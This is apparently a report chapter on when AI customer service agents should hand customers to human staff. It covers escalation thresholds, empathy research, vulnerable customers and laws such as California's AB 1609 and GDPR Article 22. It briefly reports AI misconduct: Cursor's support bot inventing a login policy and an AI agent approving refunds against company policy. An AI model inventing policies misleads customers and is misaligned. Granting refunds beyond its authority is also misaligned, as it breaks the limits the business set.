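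Zheng and colleagues scored a missed escalation as five times worse than an unneeded one. Correct choices earned a point, so under this scoring a model should escalate whenever there is more than a 25% chance that the case needs it. With a ratio of ten to one, the threshold would be about 15%. The team chose these ratios to reflect caution and did not derive them from measured harm.

The episodes are invented, one author decided which actions were correct, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current service agent would miss an emergency. But the tendency to identify a risk and then ask another question is worth testing for in any agent.

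### Reputation

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a support email signed "Sam" told them this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI bot, and there was no such policy. The story spread on Hacker News and Reddit, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Others complained that the company had not been open about using AI. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

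A company can estimate this kind of loss afterwards by multiplying the number of cancellations above the usual level by the profit it expected from each customer. Beforehand, it has to guess how likely an error is to become public. If one wrong answer in 20,000 becomes public and costs the invented insurer £100,000 in lost business, the average cost is £5 per error, and on that basis an £8 handover would never be worthwhile.

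The company bears most of this loss, but customers also lose if they give up a useful service because of a rule that does not exist. A correction may not reach everyone who saw the original answer. A handover threshold would have helped at Cursor only if the bot's confidence in the invented policy had been low. Blocking any policy statement that the agent can't trace to a written document would be safer.

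### Rare and severe harm

Averages are misleading when a few cases carry most of the risk. Suppose the invented insurer's agent answers 10,000 questions a month about what a policy covers. In 9,990, an error would cost £20. In the other ten, it would cost at least £50,000, because the customer is in hospital and might leave without treatment if the agent wrongly told them they had no cover.

An error costs about £70 on average, which gives an accuracy threshold of 86% for letting the agent answer alone. The agent answers 96% of all questions correctly, so the insurer lets it settle them all. But when the customer is in hospital, it is right only 60% of the time, and its four errors a month in those cases cost £200,000. Handing only those ten cases a month to staff would cost £80, plus an expected £15,000 from staff errors.

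The agent's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Getting all ten hospital cases wrong instead of right would lower its overall accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the healthcare benchmark, the best model's accuracy fell from 97% on plain episodes to 78% when information conflicted. If one real case in 100 contained such a conflict, the model's average would still be 96.8%.

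Accuracy figures for safety checks have the same weakness. Atreya and colleagues report that the guardrails of NatWest's triage agent were 96 to 98% accurate. But if only 2% of conversations should trigger a guardrail, a guardrail that never triggered would be 98% accurate.

Testing rare cases takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000, the insurer would need about 3,000 tests with no errors. One loss of £50,000 also adds as much to the average loss as 2,500 losses of £20, although most customers could absorb £20 and few could absorb £50,000.

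### One error repeated across thousands of customers

Suppose an insurer's staff settle 1,000 refunds, with a 3% chance of getting each one wrong. They will get about 30 wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 50. Now suppose an AI agent settles them instead, and there is a 3% chance that it has misread the refund rule and gets all 1,000 wrong. The average is still 30 errors, but the actual number will be either none or 1,000. If each error costs £200, the expected loss is £6,000 in both cases, but the agent could cost the insurer £200,000.

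Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described an AI customer service agent that approved refunds against company policy, according to the news site Digital Today. The site also reports that a drinks maker's AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Both accounts are second-hand, but they show how an automated system can repeat a mistake until someone notices.

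When the agent repeats an error, the total loss is the loss per case multiplied by the number of cases a day and the number of days before anyone notices. If the agent wrongly refuses 50 refunds of £30 a day for 20 days, customers lose £30,000. Staff could check the first 20 decisions under a new refund rule for £160, at £8 per check, and would probably notice the mistake on the first day. The same check makes sense after a change of model.

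If a company keeps good records, a repeated error is easier to correct than scattered ones because the company can search for every affected customer. Changing the agent's instructions is not enough. An Air Canada employee noted the chatbot's mistake so the airline could update the chatbot, but an update would not help customers who had already bought tickets because of the old answer.

### When a fixed rule should replace the calculation

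The threshold is useful only if the company has reasonable estimates of p, q and L. A fixed rule is better when cases are too rare to measure the agent's accuracy, when nobody can put a sensible price on the harm, or when one loss would be more than the customer or company could bear. The law may also require a person regardless of the calculation.

The invented insurer gives any customer who mentions worrying symptoms the local emergency number and hands them over to a nurse. It makes 300 of these handovers a month, at £10 each because a nurse's time costs more, and most of the customers turn out not to need a nurse. This policy costs £3,000 a month, so it pays for itself if it prevents one £50,000 loss every 16 months.

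An escalation rule depends on reliably detecting the cases it applies to. Zheng and colleagues built a system that decided which cases to escalate by searching for phrases suggesting danger, contradictions or missing information. It reduced missed escalations to between 12 and 24%, but escalated 7 to 17% of the cases that did not require it. The system recognised all 30 original phrases but none of the versions the team reworded, for example by replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea". It also mistook "pharmacy, lot number" for a numb arm, because those words contain "arm" and "numb".

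A program that compared meanings instead of exact words recognised nine of the ten reworded danger signs, but only three of the ten reworded signs of missing information. Written instructions can't reliably replace a rule either. Telling the models to watch for risks raised one model's share of correct escalations from 52% to 68%, but lowered another's from 64% to 52%, because the second model asked for clarification more often instead.

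Where possible, a rule should therefore depend on facts in the company's records, such as the amount of a claim, rather than on the customer's wording. The invented insurer has no useful estimate of p for the disputed £48,000 air ambulance bill, because it sees only a few such disputes a year and qualified doctors disagree about them. Its rule sends every claim with conflicting medical opinions to a staff member with the authority to settle it. It uses the threshold for address changes and ordinary refunds, because it has thousands of checked decisions on those.

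## Distress and the need for empathy

The handover threshold gives the wrong result for the widow who wants to cancel her late husband's policy with the invented travel insurer. The AI service agent would almost certainly get the cancellation right, and an error would be easy to reverse, so by that calculation the agent should keep her request. The reason to offer her a person is her grief. People usually say she needs empathy, a word that covers three needs.

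A distressed customer needs her insurer to recognise what has happened and how she may feel, and to reply in fitting words. She may also need a person who cares how things turn out for her and can act on that concern, for instance by waiving a form.

Current language models are good at choosing appropriate words, at least in writing. They can recognise distress when a customer describes it, but do so less reliably when she doesn't. The last need requires a person by definition, although a company can give its AI agent some of that person's authority, as the fictional insurer does by giving its agent a goodwill budget.

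### How readers rate AI-written sympathy

In most studies, readers find AI-written replies to people in difficulty more empathic than replies by humans. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons. Thirteen favoured the chatbot, and the other two, both in dermatology, favoured the clinicians. In the studies with usable figures, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average, or about two points on a ten-point scale. One comparison, which was close to customer service, set GPT-4 against hospital staff who answer patients' complaints, and readers rated GPT-4 as more empathic.

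Busy clinicians may write curt replies, so a fairer test would use people trained to give support. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) recruited volunteers from a Toronto crisis line for *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. In one of their four experiments, 247 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a reply from GPT-4 and one from a volunteer. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 3.47 for the volunteers' replies, and the gap was wider for the bad experiences. However, the volunteers had trained for phone calls but had to reply in writing.

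Chatbots' advantage in empathy ratings may come partly from the length of their replies. In one study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues, full-length chatbot replies scored higher for empathy than replies from plastic surgery staff, but the difference for brief chatbot replies was not statistically significant. The advantage may therefore be smaller in customer service, where messages are usually brief.

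*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that models have learned a formula people like. The researchers labelled each phrase in 593 replies to Reddit posts from people seeking support. Nearly all the AI replies restated the writer's problem, and around nine in ten or more also validated the writer's feelings and gave advice. One template, a fixed sequence of such moves, matched 83 to 90% of the AI replies, while human replies were more varied.

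Few of the AI replies asked a question (1 to 11%, depending on the model) or offered help (0 to 11%), though both matter in customer service. The models were writing a single reply of at most 150 words, which may have discouraged questions. A company should still check whether its agent consoles customers without finding out what they need. A widow who has to write to an insurer, a bank and a phone company in the same week may also tire of reading the same formula.

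### What happens when readers know it is AI

People value the same empathic reply less when they believe it came from an AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants who believed a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who knew it came from an AI, and it left them feeling better. They valued it less if they suspected that the person had used AI.

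*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of these studies with a newer model and 272 participants. Each participant described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. Participants rated replies credited to a person 0.47 standard deviations higher for empathy than replies credited to an AI, compared with 0.34 in the original study.

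These experiments can't show whether good wording makes up for the AI label, because an AI wrote every reply. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) varied both the author and the label in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*. Their 1,454 participants each read a patient's question from an online forum and a reply from a physician or a chatbot. The researchers told some participants the true author and others the wrong one. The table shows the average empathy ratings out of 5.

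| | Reader believes a chatbot wrote it | Reader believes a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A chatbot wrote it** | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| **A physician wrote it** | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The chatbot's wording raised ratings by about a point, while the chatbot label lowered them by about a third of a point. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a larger effect from labeling. When their participants knew who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points.

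The AI label seems to weaken claims of shared feeling most. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants whether the writer of some relationship advice seemed to detect the other person's emotions, to feel something similar and to be motivated to help. The label had no significant effect in their first experiment, but the team excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The second experiment repeated the label on every page. The AI label then lowered ratings of the advice as a whole from 3.91 to 3.60 and ratings of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no significant effect on ratings of emotion detection or motivation to help, though the result for motivation narrowly missed the team's strict cut-off. Zhao also found no significant loss for understanding, but found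 significant losses for both shared feeling and motivation to help.

A service agent that customers know to be an AI should show that it has understood and say what will happen next. Sentences like "I'm heartbroken for you" are the most likely to sound false.

People also tend to choose a human when they can. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep, and to choose each time whether to read a reply from a person or an AI. Across three studies they chose a person 57 to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies they did choose higher. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a summary of the research, reports the same pattern overall, including when participants described situations from their own lives.

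Not everyone shares that preference. Between 11 and 25% of participants chose the AI in most of their trials. However, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants in the research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting an immediate one from a chatbot. A company that forces either option on every grieving customer will disappoint many of them.

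### From short texts to service contacts

These studies are weak evidence about customer service because readers judged a single message, and that text was the only help offered. Customers may also need action, such as a refund. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information, because a question would have implied that the conversation continued. In customer service, that question may be the most useful part of the reply.

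Many of the raters were also judging replies to other people's problems. Festor and colleagues point out that someone in acute need of support may react differently from someone rating advice for a stranger. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people received replies to their own problems. When the replies were accurately labeled, participants felt equally heard by the AI and by a person. This suggests that AI can match a person's written reply, a weaker claim than those raters' judgments would support.

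The measures were also rough. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 14 used an unvalidated scale, and six had a serious risk of bias. Results could also depend on the language. In one study of answers to questions about lupus, patients who rated the English versions gave ChatGPT's answers 1.32 points more than the specialists' answers on a ten-point scale. For the Chinese versions, the difference was only 0.18 points and could have been due to chance.

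A well-phrased message can make a failure worse. If the invented insurer's agent tells the widow how sorry it is and then asks for a death certificate she has already sent twice, the sympathy will sound insincere. The insurer should therefore judge these contacts by whether the policy ended on the right date, whether the refund arrived and how many times she had to explain that her husband had died. It also can't rely on software to judge tone, because automatic and expert ratings of empathy agreed only about 60% of the time in tests by Atreya and colleagues at NatWest.

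### Anger at the service and distress from an event

When the service causes a customer's anger, fixing the fault is usually the best remedy. For example, a customer of the invented insurer writes in capital letters that he has waited three weeks for a £30 refund. The agent finds that the payment failed because his account number had a digit missing. It apologises, asks for the right number and sends the money the same day. Transferring him to a staff member would have made him wait again, and the staff member could have done nothing more for him.

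A customer writing for the third time about the same refund has good reason to doubt the automated agent's promises, so a person should take over and see the payment through. A person should also take over when the agent cannot fix the fault a customer reports.

Distress caused by an event is different because the company didn't cause it and can't remove it by completing the transaction. The request may also be only a small part of what the customer needs. The table gives examples from the invented insurer.

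| Event | What the customer asks for | What a person may need to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Bereavement | To cancel a policy | Other policies, paperwork and a possible claim |
| Serious illness | To move a trip by six months | Whether the diagnosis affects her cover |
| Financial hardship | To skip one payment | An arrangement that he can keep to, and cover that he may lose |
| Abuse | To remove her name from a joint policy | A safe way to contact her |
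| Risk of self-harm | To cancel everything because "it won't matter soon" | Immediate safety |

In the abuse case, emailing the usual confirmation to both policyholders may reveal the customer's new address to the person she has left, even though her request looks like routine administration. The agent should hold all automatic messages until a trained staff member has asked how to reach her safely. If there is a risk of self-harm, the agent should give the customer a crisis line number immediately, because even a two-minute queue is too long.

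In all five cases, the agent should offer to bring in a person at the start. A customer who gets the offer only after ten messages has already told a painful story once and may have to tell it again. By then, the agent may also have applied an ordinary rule, such as a payment deadline, that a staff member would have relaxed.

### Vulnerable customers

Regulators use the category of vulnerability, which is broader than distress. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, describes vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm doesn't take enough care. Its 2021 guidance lists four sources of vulnerability: poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or digital skills. The regulator reviewed how firms treat these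 customers and decided in March 2025 to leave the guidance unchanged.

Vulnerability is too common to be a trigger for handovers. The regulator's surveys have found at least one sign of it in about half of British adults. If the invented insurer's customers are typical, about 15,000 of the 30,000 contacts its agent closes each month come from people in this group. Handing over all of these contacts would raise the number its staff deal with from 10,000 to 25,000. Most of these customers don't need a person for a simple task such as changing an address. A customer with poor eyesight may need larger text, and one with little confidence in reading may need shorter sentences, but software can provide both.

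The guidance also expects firms to make it easy for customers to say what they need. The invented insurer's agent tells customers at the start that they can mention anything that would make the contact easier. If a customer says she is deaf and cannot take calls, the insurer records this, with her permission, so that nobody rings her about a claim.

### Why a known event is a better trigger than tone

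Some companies try to detect distress with a program that scores the tone of each message for emotions such as anger or sadness. A high score transfers the customer to a person. A man angry about a missing £30 would score high, but a widow might write "Please cancel policy 4471. The policyholder has died", which contains no emotional words. People hide distress because they are private, exhausted or used to dealing with officials, and a score based on wording will miss many of them.

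The accuracy of such a program is also hard to establish. Developers usually compare its scores with labels from people who read the same messages, but those people are also guessing how the customer felt. High agreement would show only that the scores match the readers' guesses, and both could be wrong about a customer who hid her feelings.

Language and culture make distress harder to detect. One customer may apologise for the trouble before mentioning a death, and another who writes in his second language may sound blunt when he is frightened. A company should test its detector separately for each language and large customer group, and check what happens to messages the system can't handle. NatWest's triage agent, for example, blocks messages that are not in English. Unless such a filter starts a handover, a customer who slips into her first language under stress could get an error message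 when she most needs a person.

An event is easier to establish than a customer's distress. Two reviewers can agree that a message reports a death even if they disagree about how upset the writer is. The event may also be in the company's records, as when a hospital has already billed the insurer, so the customer doesn't have to describe it.

Suppose that 300 of the 30,000 contacts closed by the insurer's agent come from customers distressed by an event. A tone detector flags 240 of them, but also 1,485 (5%) of the other 29,700. A check for known events flags only 190 of the 300, because some customers never mention what happened, but it wrongly flags just 60 others. About three in four of the event check's handovers are needed, compared with one in seven of the tone detector's. The tone detector reaches 50 more distressed customers but makes 1,425 more unneeded handovers. At £8 each, these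 extra handovers cost £11,400 a month, or £228 for each additional distressed customer reached.

These figures are assumptions, and a better tone detector would make the comparison closer. Tone is still useful for triggering smaller changes than a handover. The hypothetical insurer starts a handover when it detects an event. When it detects only an upset tone, the agent writes more briefly, drops any sales messages and adds a sentence reminding the customer that a person is available, so a false alarm lengthens the reply by only that sentence.

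Event triggers can misidentify events. "We lost my dad in March" reports a death, while "we lost my dad at Gatwick" probably doesn't. A list of phrases will confuse the two, like the phrase search in the healthcare tests by Zheng and colleagues. The insurer can instead use a language model to check each message for a specific fact, such as whether it reports that an insured person has died, and can test the model on many rewordings. Event triggers can also flag events that cause no distress. A solicitor winding up an estate may report deaths every week and want only a quick confirmation.

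### When customers would rather tell a machine

Some customers find it easier to tell a machine than a person about something embarrassing. A traveller may have to declare a sexually transmitted infection, a stay in a psychiatric hospital or a problem with alcohol before he can buy travel insurance. If the insurer transferred him to a human agent whenever a sensitive subject came up, he might leave the condition out to avoid discussing it with a person, and the insurer could later refuse his claim.

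Research on disclosure partly supports this. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite work suggesting that people reveal more personal information to a machine, partly because the exchange is anonymous and perhaps because they don't fear being judged. They also describe an experiment where people talked about their emotions for 25 minutes and benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. *Do people want empathy from AI?* describes an academic who turns to ChatGPT after a journal rejects her paper because she is embarrassed in front of her colleagues.

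This evidence doesn't come from service contacts, where the customer is seldom anonymous. The insurer knows his name, and staff may read the conversation later. The agent shouldn't encourage him to talk by implying that he is anonymous or that nobody will read what he says. It should tell him who can see his answers if he asks, and ideally before he gives them.

Embarrassment and distress can also occur together. A customer who has lost his job may be ashamed to discuss his debts and still need an arrangement that only a staff member can approve. The agent can collect the details in writing and pass them to staff, so that the customer gets a decision without having to explain himself aloud.

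### The widow's cancellation

Once the widow's message triggers the handover, the agent stops the renewal reminders addressed to her husband and checks for booked trips and open claims. It does not cancel anything yet. It replies in three short sentences: it is sorry to hear of her husband's death, a staff member who has read her message will join in about two minutes, and she can finish in writing with the automated assistant if she prefers. It doesn't ask how she is feeling, because it could do little with the answer.

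The staff member sees that the couple had booked a £2,400 cruise for May. The invented policy pays for a trip that can't go ahead because an insured person has died, but only if the policy is still in force when the claim is made. If the widow had cancelled the policy first, she would have got back £38 of premium and lost the cover for the cruise. The staff member explains this, offers to open the claim that day or ring next week, and accepts a photograph of the death certificate instead of the required certified copy. She also gives the widow a direct number so that she won't have to start again with someone else.

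A program could also have found the cruise, and the insurer makes sure it does because some widows will decline the transfer to a staff member. In addition to making that check, the staff member can judge how much to raise that day, make the exception for the certificate, and take responsibility for the claim until it is settled.

The widow can decline by pressing a button or saying so in her own words. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the agent doesn't ask her to reconsider. It tells her about the possible claim, asks only for the documents it needs and cancels the policy once she confirms. A link to a person stays on the screen throughout. A staff member reads the conversation the next working day, while the insurer can still restore the policy, and contacts her only if something has gone wrong.

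If nobody is free when she writes, the agent says so and lets her choose a time for a call or continue in writing. The policy stays in force while she waits.

Her choice applies only to the cancellation. If she later writes that she can't see the point of going on, the agent immediately gives her a crisis line number and brings in a trained staff member, even though she declined the first transfer.

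## When the law or the customer requires a person

The law sometimes requires a company to provide a person, regardless of its own handover threshold. Some laws give customers a right of access, which lets them reach a staff member on request. Others give a right of review, which lets them have a person reconsider an automated decision. A few laws reserve a decision for a qualified person, such as a doctor who must judge whether treatment is necessary.

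A company has to build one process for decisions the law reserves for a person, such as a doctor, and another for customers who want to reach staff, because neither can replace the other. For example, a company that has a doctor sign every refusal still has to give customers a way past the phone menu.

### California's right to reach a person

California was the first US state to set a time limit for handovers, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

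The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects customers whose account address is in California. During business hours, such a company must let customers ask for a person on every channel it uses to serve them, through a commonly understood command, menu option or spoken request. The company must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer to a staff member within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. After it connects her, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A company that had no phone line on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to open one, as long as customers can reach a person promptly in some other way.

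The appointment option weakens the 15-minute limit, because a company can comply by offering everyone a call the next day. That is fine for a billing question but useless to a traveller whose flight leaves in two hours. The law also doesn't require the staff member to be able to solve the problem, so a customer might reach a clerk in five minutes and learn that only a manager can help. The one-hour limit includes queues for escalation, which at least discourages companies from passing customers between departments for hours.

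Under AB 1609, a company shows good faith by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Missing the 15-minute limit on one busy day is therefore not automatically a violation, and the law also excuses delays due to emergencies and outages. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. However, National Law Review warns that customers may try to sue over breaches of AB 1609 under California's Unfair Competition Law.

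The bill was stricter, with a five-minute limit, when the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced it in January. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026) reports that a branch of the Communications Workers of America sponsored it. Unions that represent call-centre staff and the companies that opposed the bill both have an interest in such a law.

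In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (June 2026), the California Chamber of Commerce set out the objections of insurers, banks, technology companies and other businesses. It argued that fixed time limits would rush staff, force companies to employ enough people for the busiest hour of the year, and stop them from putting urgent cases first. It also wanted the right to a person to apply only after a chatbot had failed, and penalties to apply only to repeated or wilful violations.

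The objection about urgent cases is partly valid. If a customer in hospital and 40 customers who want receipts ask for a person at once, the hypothetical insurer should not serve them in order of arrival. But the final law lets a company call the 40 back the next day, which answers much of the objection. Legislators also added outages and power shutoffs to the list of excuses, as the Chamber had asked. A customer can ask for a person in her first message, because the law does not require the chatbot to fail first.

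### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that sets no time limit but is stricter about how customers reach a person. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever the company is based. It would cover older phone menus as well as AI.

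Under the New York proposal described in Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026), customers could ask for a person in one step, such as pressing a button or saying a word, without answering more automated questions or giving a reason. If nobody were free or the queue were unreasonably long, the company would have to explain how else to get help from a person, for example by leaving a message with a stated reply time. Airlines and national banks would be exempt because federal law governs them.

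If a company offered no such route, the city would presume that the company was deceiving customers unless it could prove otherwise (National Law Review, *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*). The rule would also prohibit companies from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that don't address their question (quoted in Legal 500, *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda*, 2026). Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for a third violation.

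Companies would have to keep records for three years showing whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next. Keeping these records is a burden, but a company could use them to count the customers who asked for a person and never reached one.

The proposal was not yet law when WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) described it on 26 November. Sundaram dates the public hearing to 19 November, while Legal 500 gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline.

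Steven Fulop, who heads a business group in the city, asks how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that reaching a person will help if that person has to follow a script or lacks authority, an objection that applies to every law guaranteeing access to a person.

The one-step requirement would also rule out some existing designs. In the financial platform's system that Wu and colleagues describe, program code counts a customer's requests for a person and determines whether they lead to a handover. If the code made customers ask twice, it would break the proposed rule. The invented insurer therefore treats one clear request for a person as enough to trigger a handover. Any clarifying questions stop at once, and the code starts the handover without using the language model to decide whether it is necessary.

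### Access rules in other countries

Spain's customer service law of December 2025 applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy and water. It entitles customers to speak to a person on request and sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

A 2022 federal decree in Brazil requires companies in federally regulated sectors to provide human telephone support for at least eight hours a day, according to Srivastava, a public policy consultant. He contrasts this with India, where he once tried to reach a health insurer while a relative was in hospital and gave up after 15 minutes of automated menus. An insurer that provides only the required eight hours still has to decide what its software does during the other 16, when a customer may be in an emergency abroad.

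EU law gives consumers a narrower right when they buy financial services online or by phone. Since June 2026, under Directive 2023/2673, a consumer dealing with an online tool such as a chatbot can ask for a person before signing a contract, and afterwards "in justified cases". Sector rules that already govern explanations to customers take precedence over the directive, so an insurer would have to check which rules apply to its products.

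Srivastava reports that the Dutch consumer and data protection authorities went further in October 2025, saying that existing consumer law already requires companies to make human contact available. They asked the EU to state this explicitly in its planned Digital Fairness Act. Customers in Britain have no general right to reach a person, but companies must make their contact details clear and easy to find.

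### Review of an automated decision

A customer who asks for a review wants a person to reconsider a decision already made. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

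Most of what an AI service agent does, such as changing an address, has no significant effect on the customer. Refusing a £48,000 medical claim almost certainly has one. Refusing a customer £420 is harder to classify, because that sum may be trivial to one person and a month's food to another.

A company can meet these rules by putting an approval gate before significant refusals, so that a person takes part in the decision, or by letting the agent decide and offering a review on request. At the invented insurer, approving a refusal costs £8 and handling an appeal costs £40, so the gate is cheaper if more than one in five refused customers would appeal (8/40 = 0.20). The gate also protects customers who would never appeal.

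Human review counts legally only if the reviewer has real influence over the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a staff member clicks "approve" on whatever the AI agent recommends.

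In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could claim that a contract makes an automated decision necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. Customers would keep the right to human intervention. The current wording applies until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a change and it takes effect.

Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make significant automated decisions on most legal grounds if they tell the customer and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits remain stricter for sensitive data, including health data. The air ambulance claim depends on medical reports, so the insurer could not leave it to software unless the customer explicitly consented or a narrow public-interest condition applied. The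 insurer's rule that extends the claim deadline after a hospital stay also uses health data, so asking for consent on the claim form is safer than arguing later that a decision about £420 was not significant.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a person take part at the end.

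Colorado has a weaker right of review. Its law on automated decisions covers lending, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the state's new rules extend this to servicing loans and collecting debts. After an adverse decision, a customer can ask for "meaningful human review", but the company has to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable. The company can consider the cost of the review, the possible harm and whether it has qualified staff, but it must support a refusal with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

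At an October hearing on the Colorado rules, people disagreed about what makes a review meaningful, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). One question was whether to judge a review by the reviewer's independence or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome. Changed outcomes are easier to count, but an honest reviewer would have nothing to change if the agent were always right.

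### Decisions reserved for a qualified person

Several US states restrict how health insurers use software to refuse treatment. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually since July 2026. Texas prohibits insurers from using automated systems to make these refusals, even in part, but allows the systems for administrative support.

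These laws restrict refusals much more than approvals, so the intervention point belongs before a refusal. An AI agent could approve a clearly covered treatment in seconds and send every doubtful one to a doctor. The customer would not have to ask for that review, since the law applies whether or not she knows about it.

An ordinary approval gate may not be enough. If the agent drafts a refusal and a doctor signs it, software has arguably made part of the decision, which is a problem under a rule like Texas's. The agent can instead collect the invoices, medical reports and policy wording, and leave the recommendation blank. This also stops the doctor from starting with the software's conclusion.

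The state laws don't apply to the invented British travel insurer, but it copies this design for the air ambulance claim. A doctor who has treated mountain injuries reads both medical opinions and decides whether the flight was necessary. A claims manager then decides what the policy pays. Both are needed because only the doctor has the training to judge the medical question and only the manager has the authority to settle the claim.

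### Whether the EU AI Act treats service agents as high-risk

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties generally do not apply to an AI agent that answers questions, changes bookings and pays ordinary refunds. The company must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

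The classification depends on what the system is for, so adding a function can change it. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and those that assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. A bank's agent that explains loans is probably not on the list, but it would be if it also scored applicants. A travel insurer's agent that sets premiums from customers' medical histories is a doubtful case, because travel insurance often includes medical cover. An agent that handles claims under existing policies is less likely to fit the list's wording.

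The list also includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A program that detects anger in a caller's voice is therefore likely to be high-risk, while one that reads only the words of a chat message is not. This gives companies another reason to base handovers on known events, such as a death, instead of the customer's tone.

### What customers say they want

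Many customers want a way to reach a person even where no law requires one. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. According to IT-Online, 87% said it was essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a human option, while 50% said that such AI makes their interactions easier. A customer can like the software and still want to reach a person when it fails. When Gartner asked people unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person.

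Citizens Advice, a British charity, wants providers of essential services to guarantee a "right to talk to a human". Eastern Eye, citing the Guardian, reports the charity's findings from 2026. Only 20% of British adults named chatbots as their preferred way to communicate, and almost half of those who had to use one found it unhelpful. Among people who dealt with essential services without access to a human adviser, 49% reported stress or frustration, 44% had delays and 14% gave up.

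People who had a bad experience may be more likely to remember it, and neither survey shows what customers do when they have a choice. Respondents can call a human option essential with no effort, but using it may mean waiting ten minutes in a queue. The invented insurer therefore can't use the 87% figure to work out how many staff it needs. If 87% of the 30,000 customers its agent serves each month asked for a person, the handovers would cost about £209,000 at £8 each. If 4% did, they would cost £9,600. The insurer can measure the actual share by putting the button on every screen for a month and counting how many customers use it.

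### Reluctance to start with a chatbot

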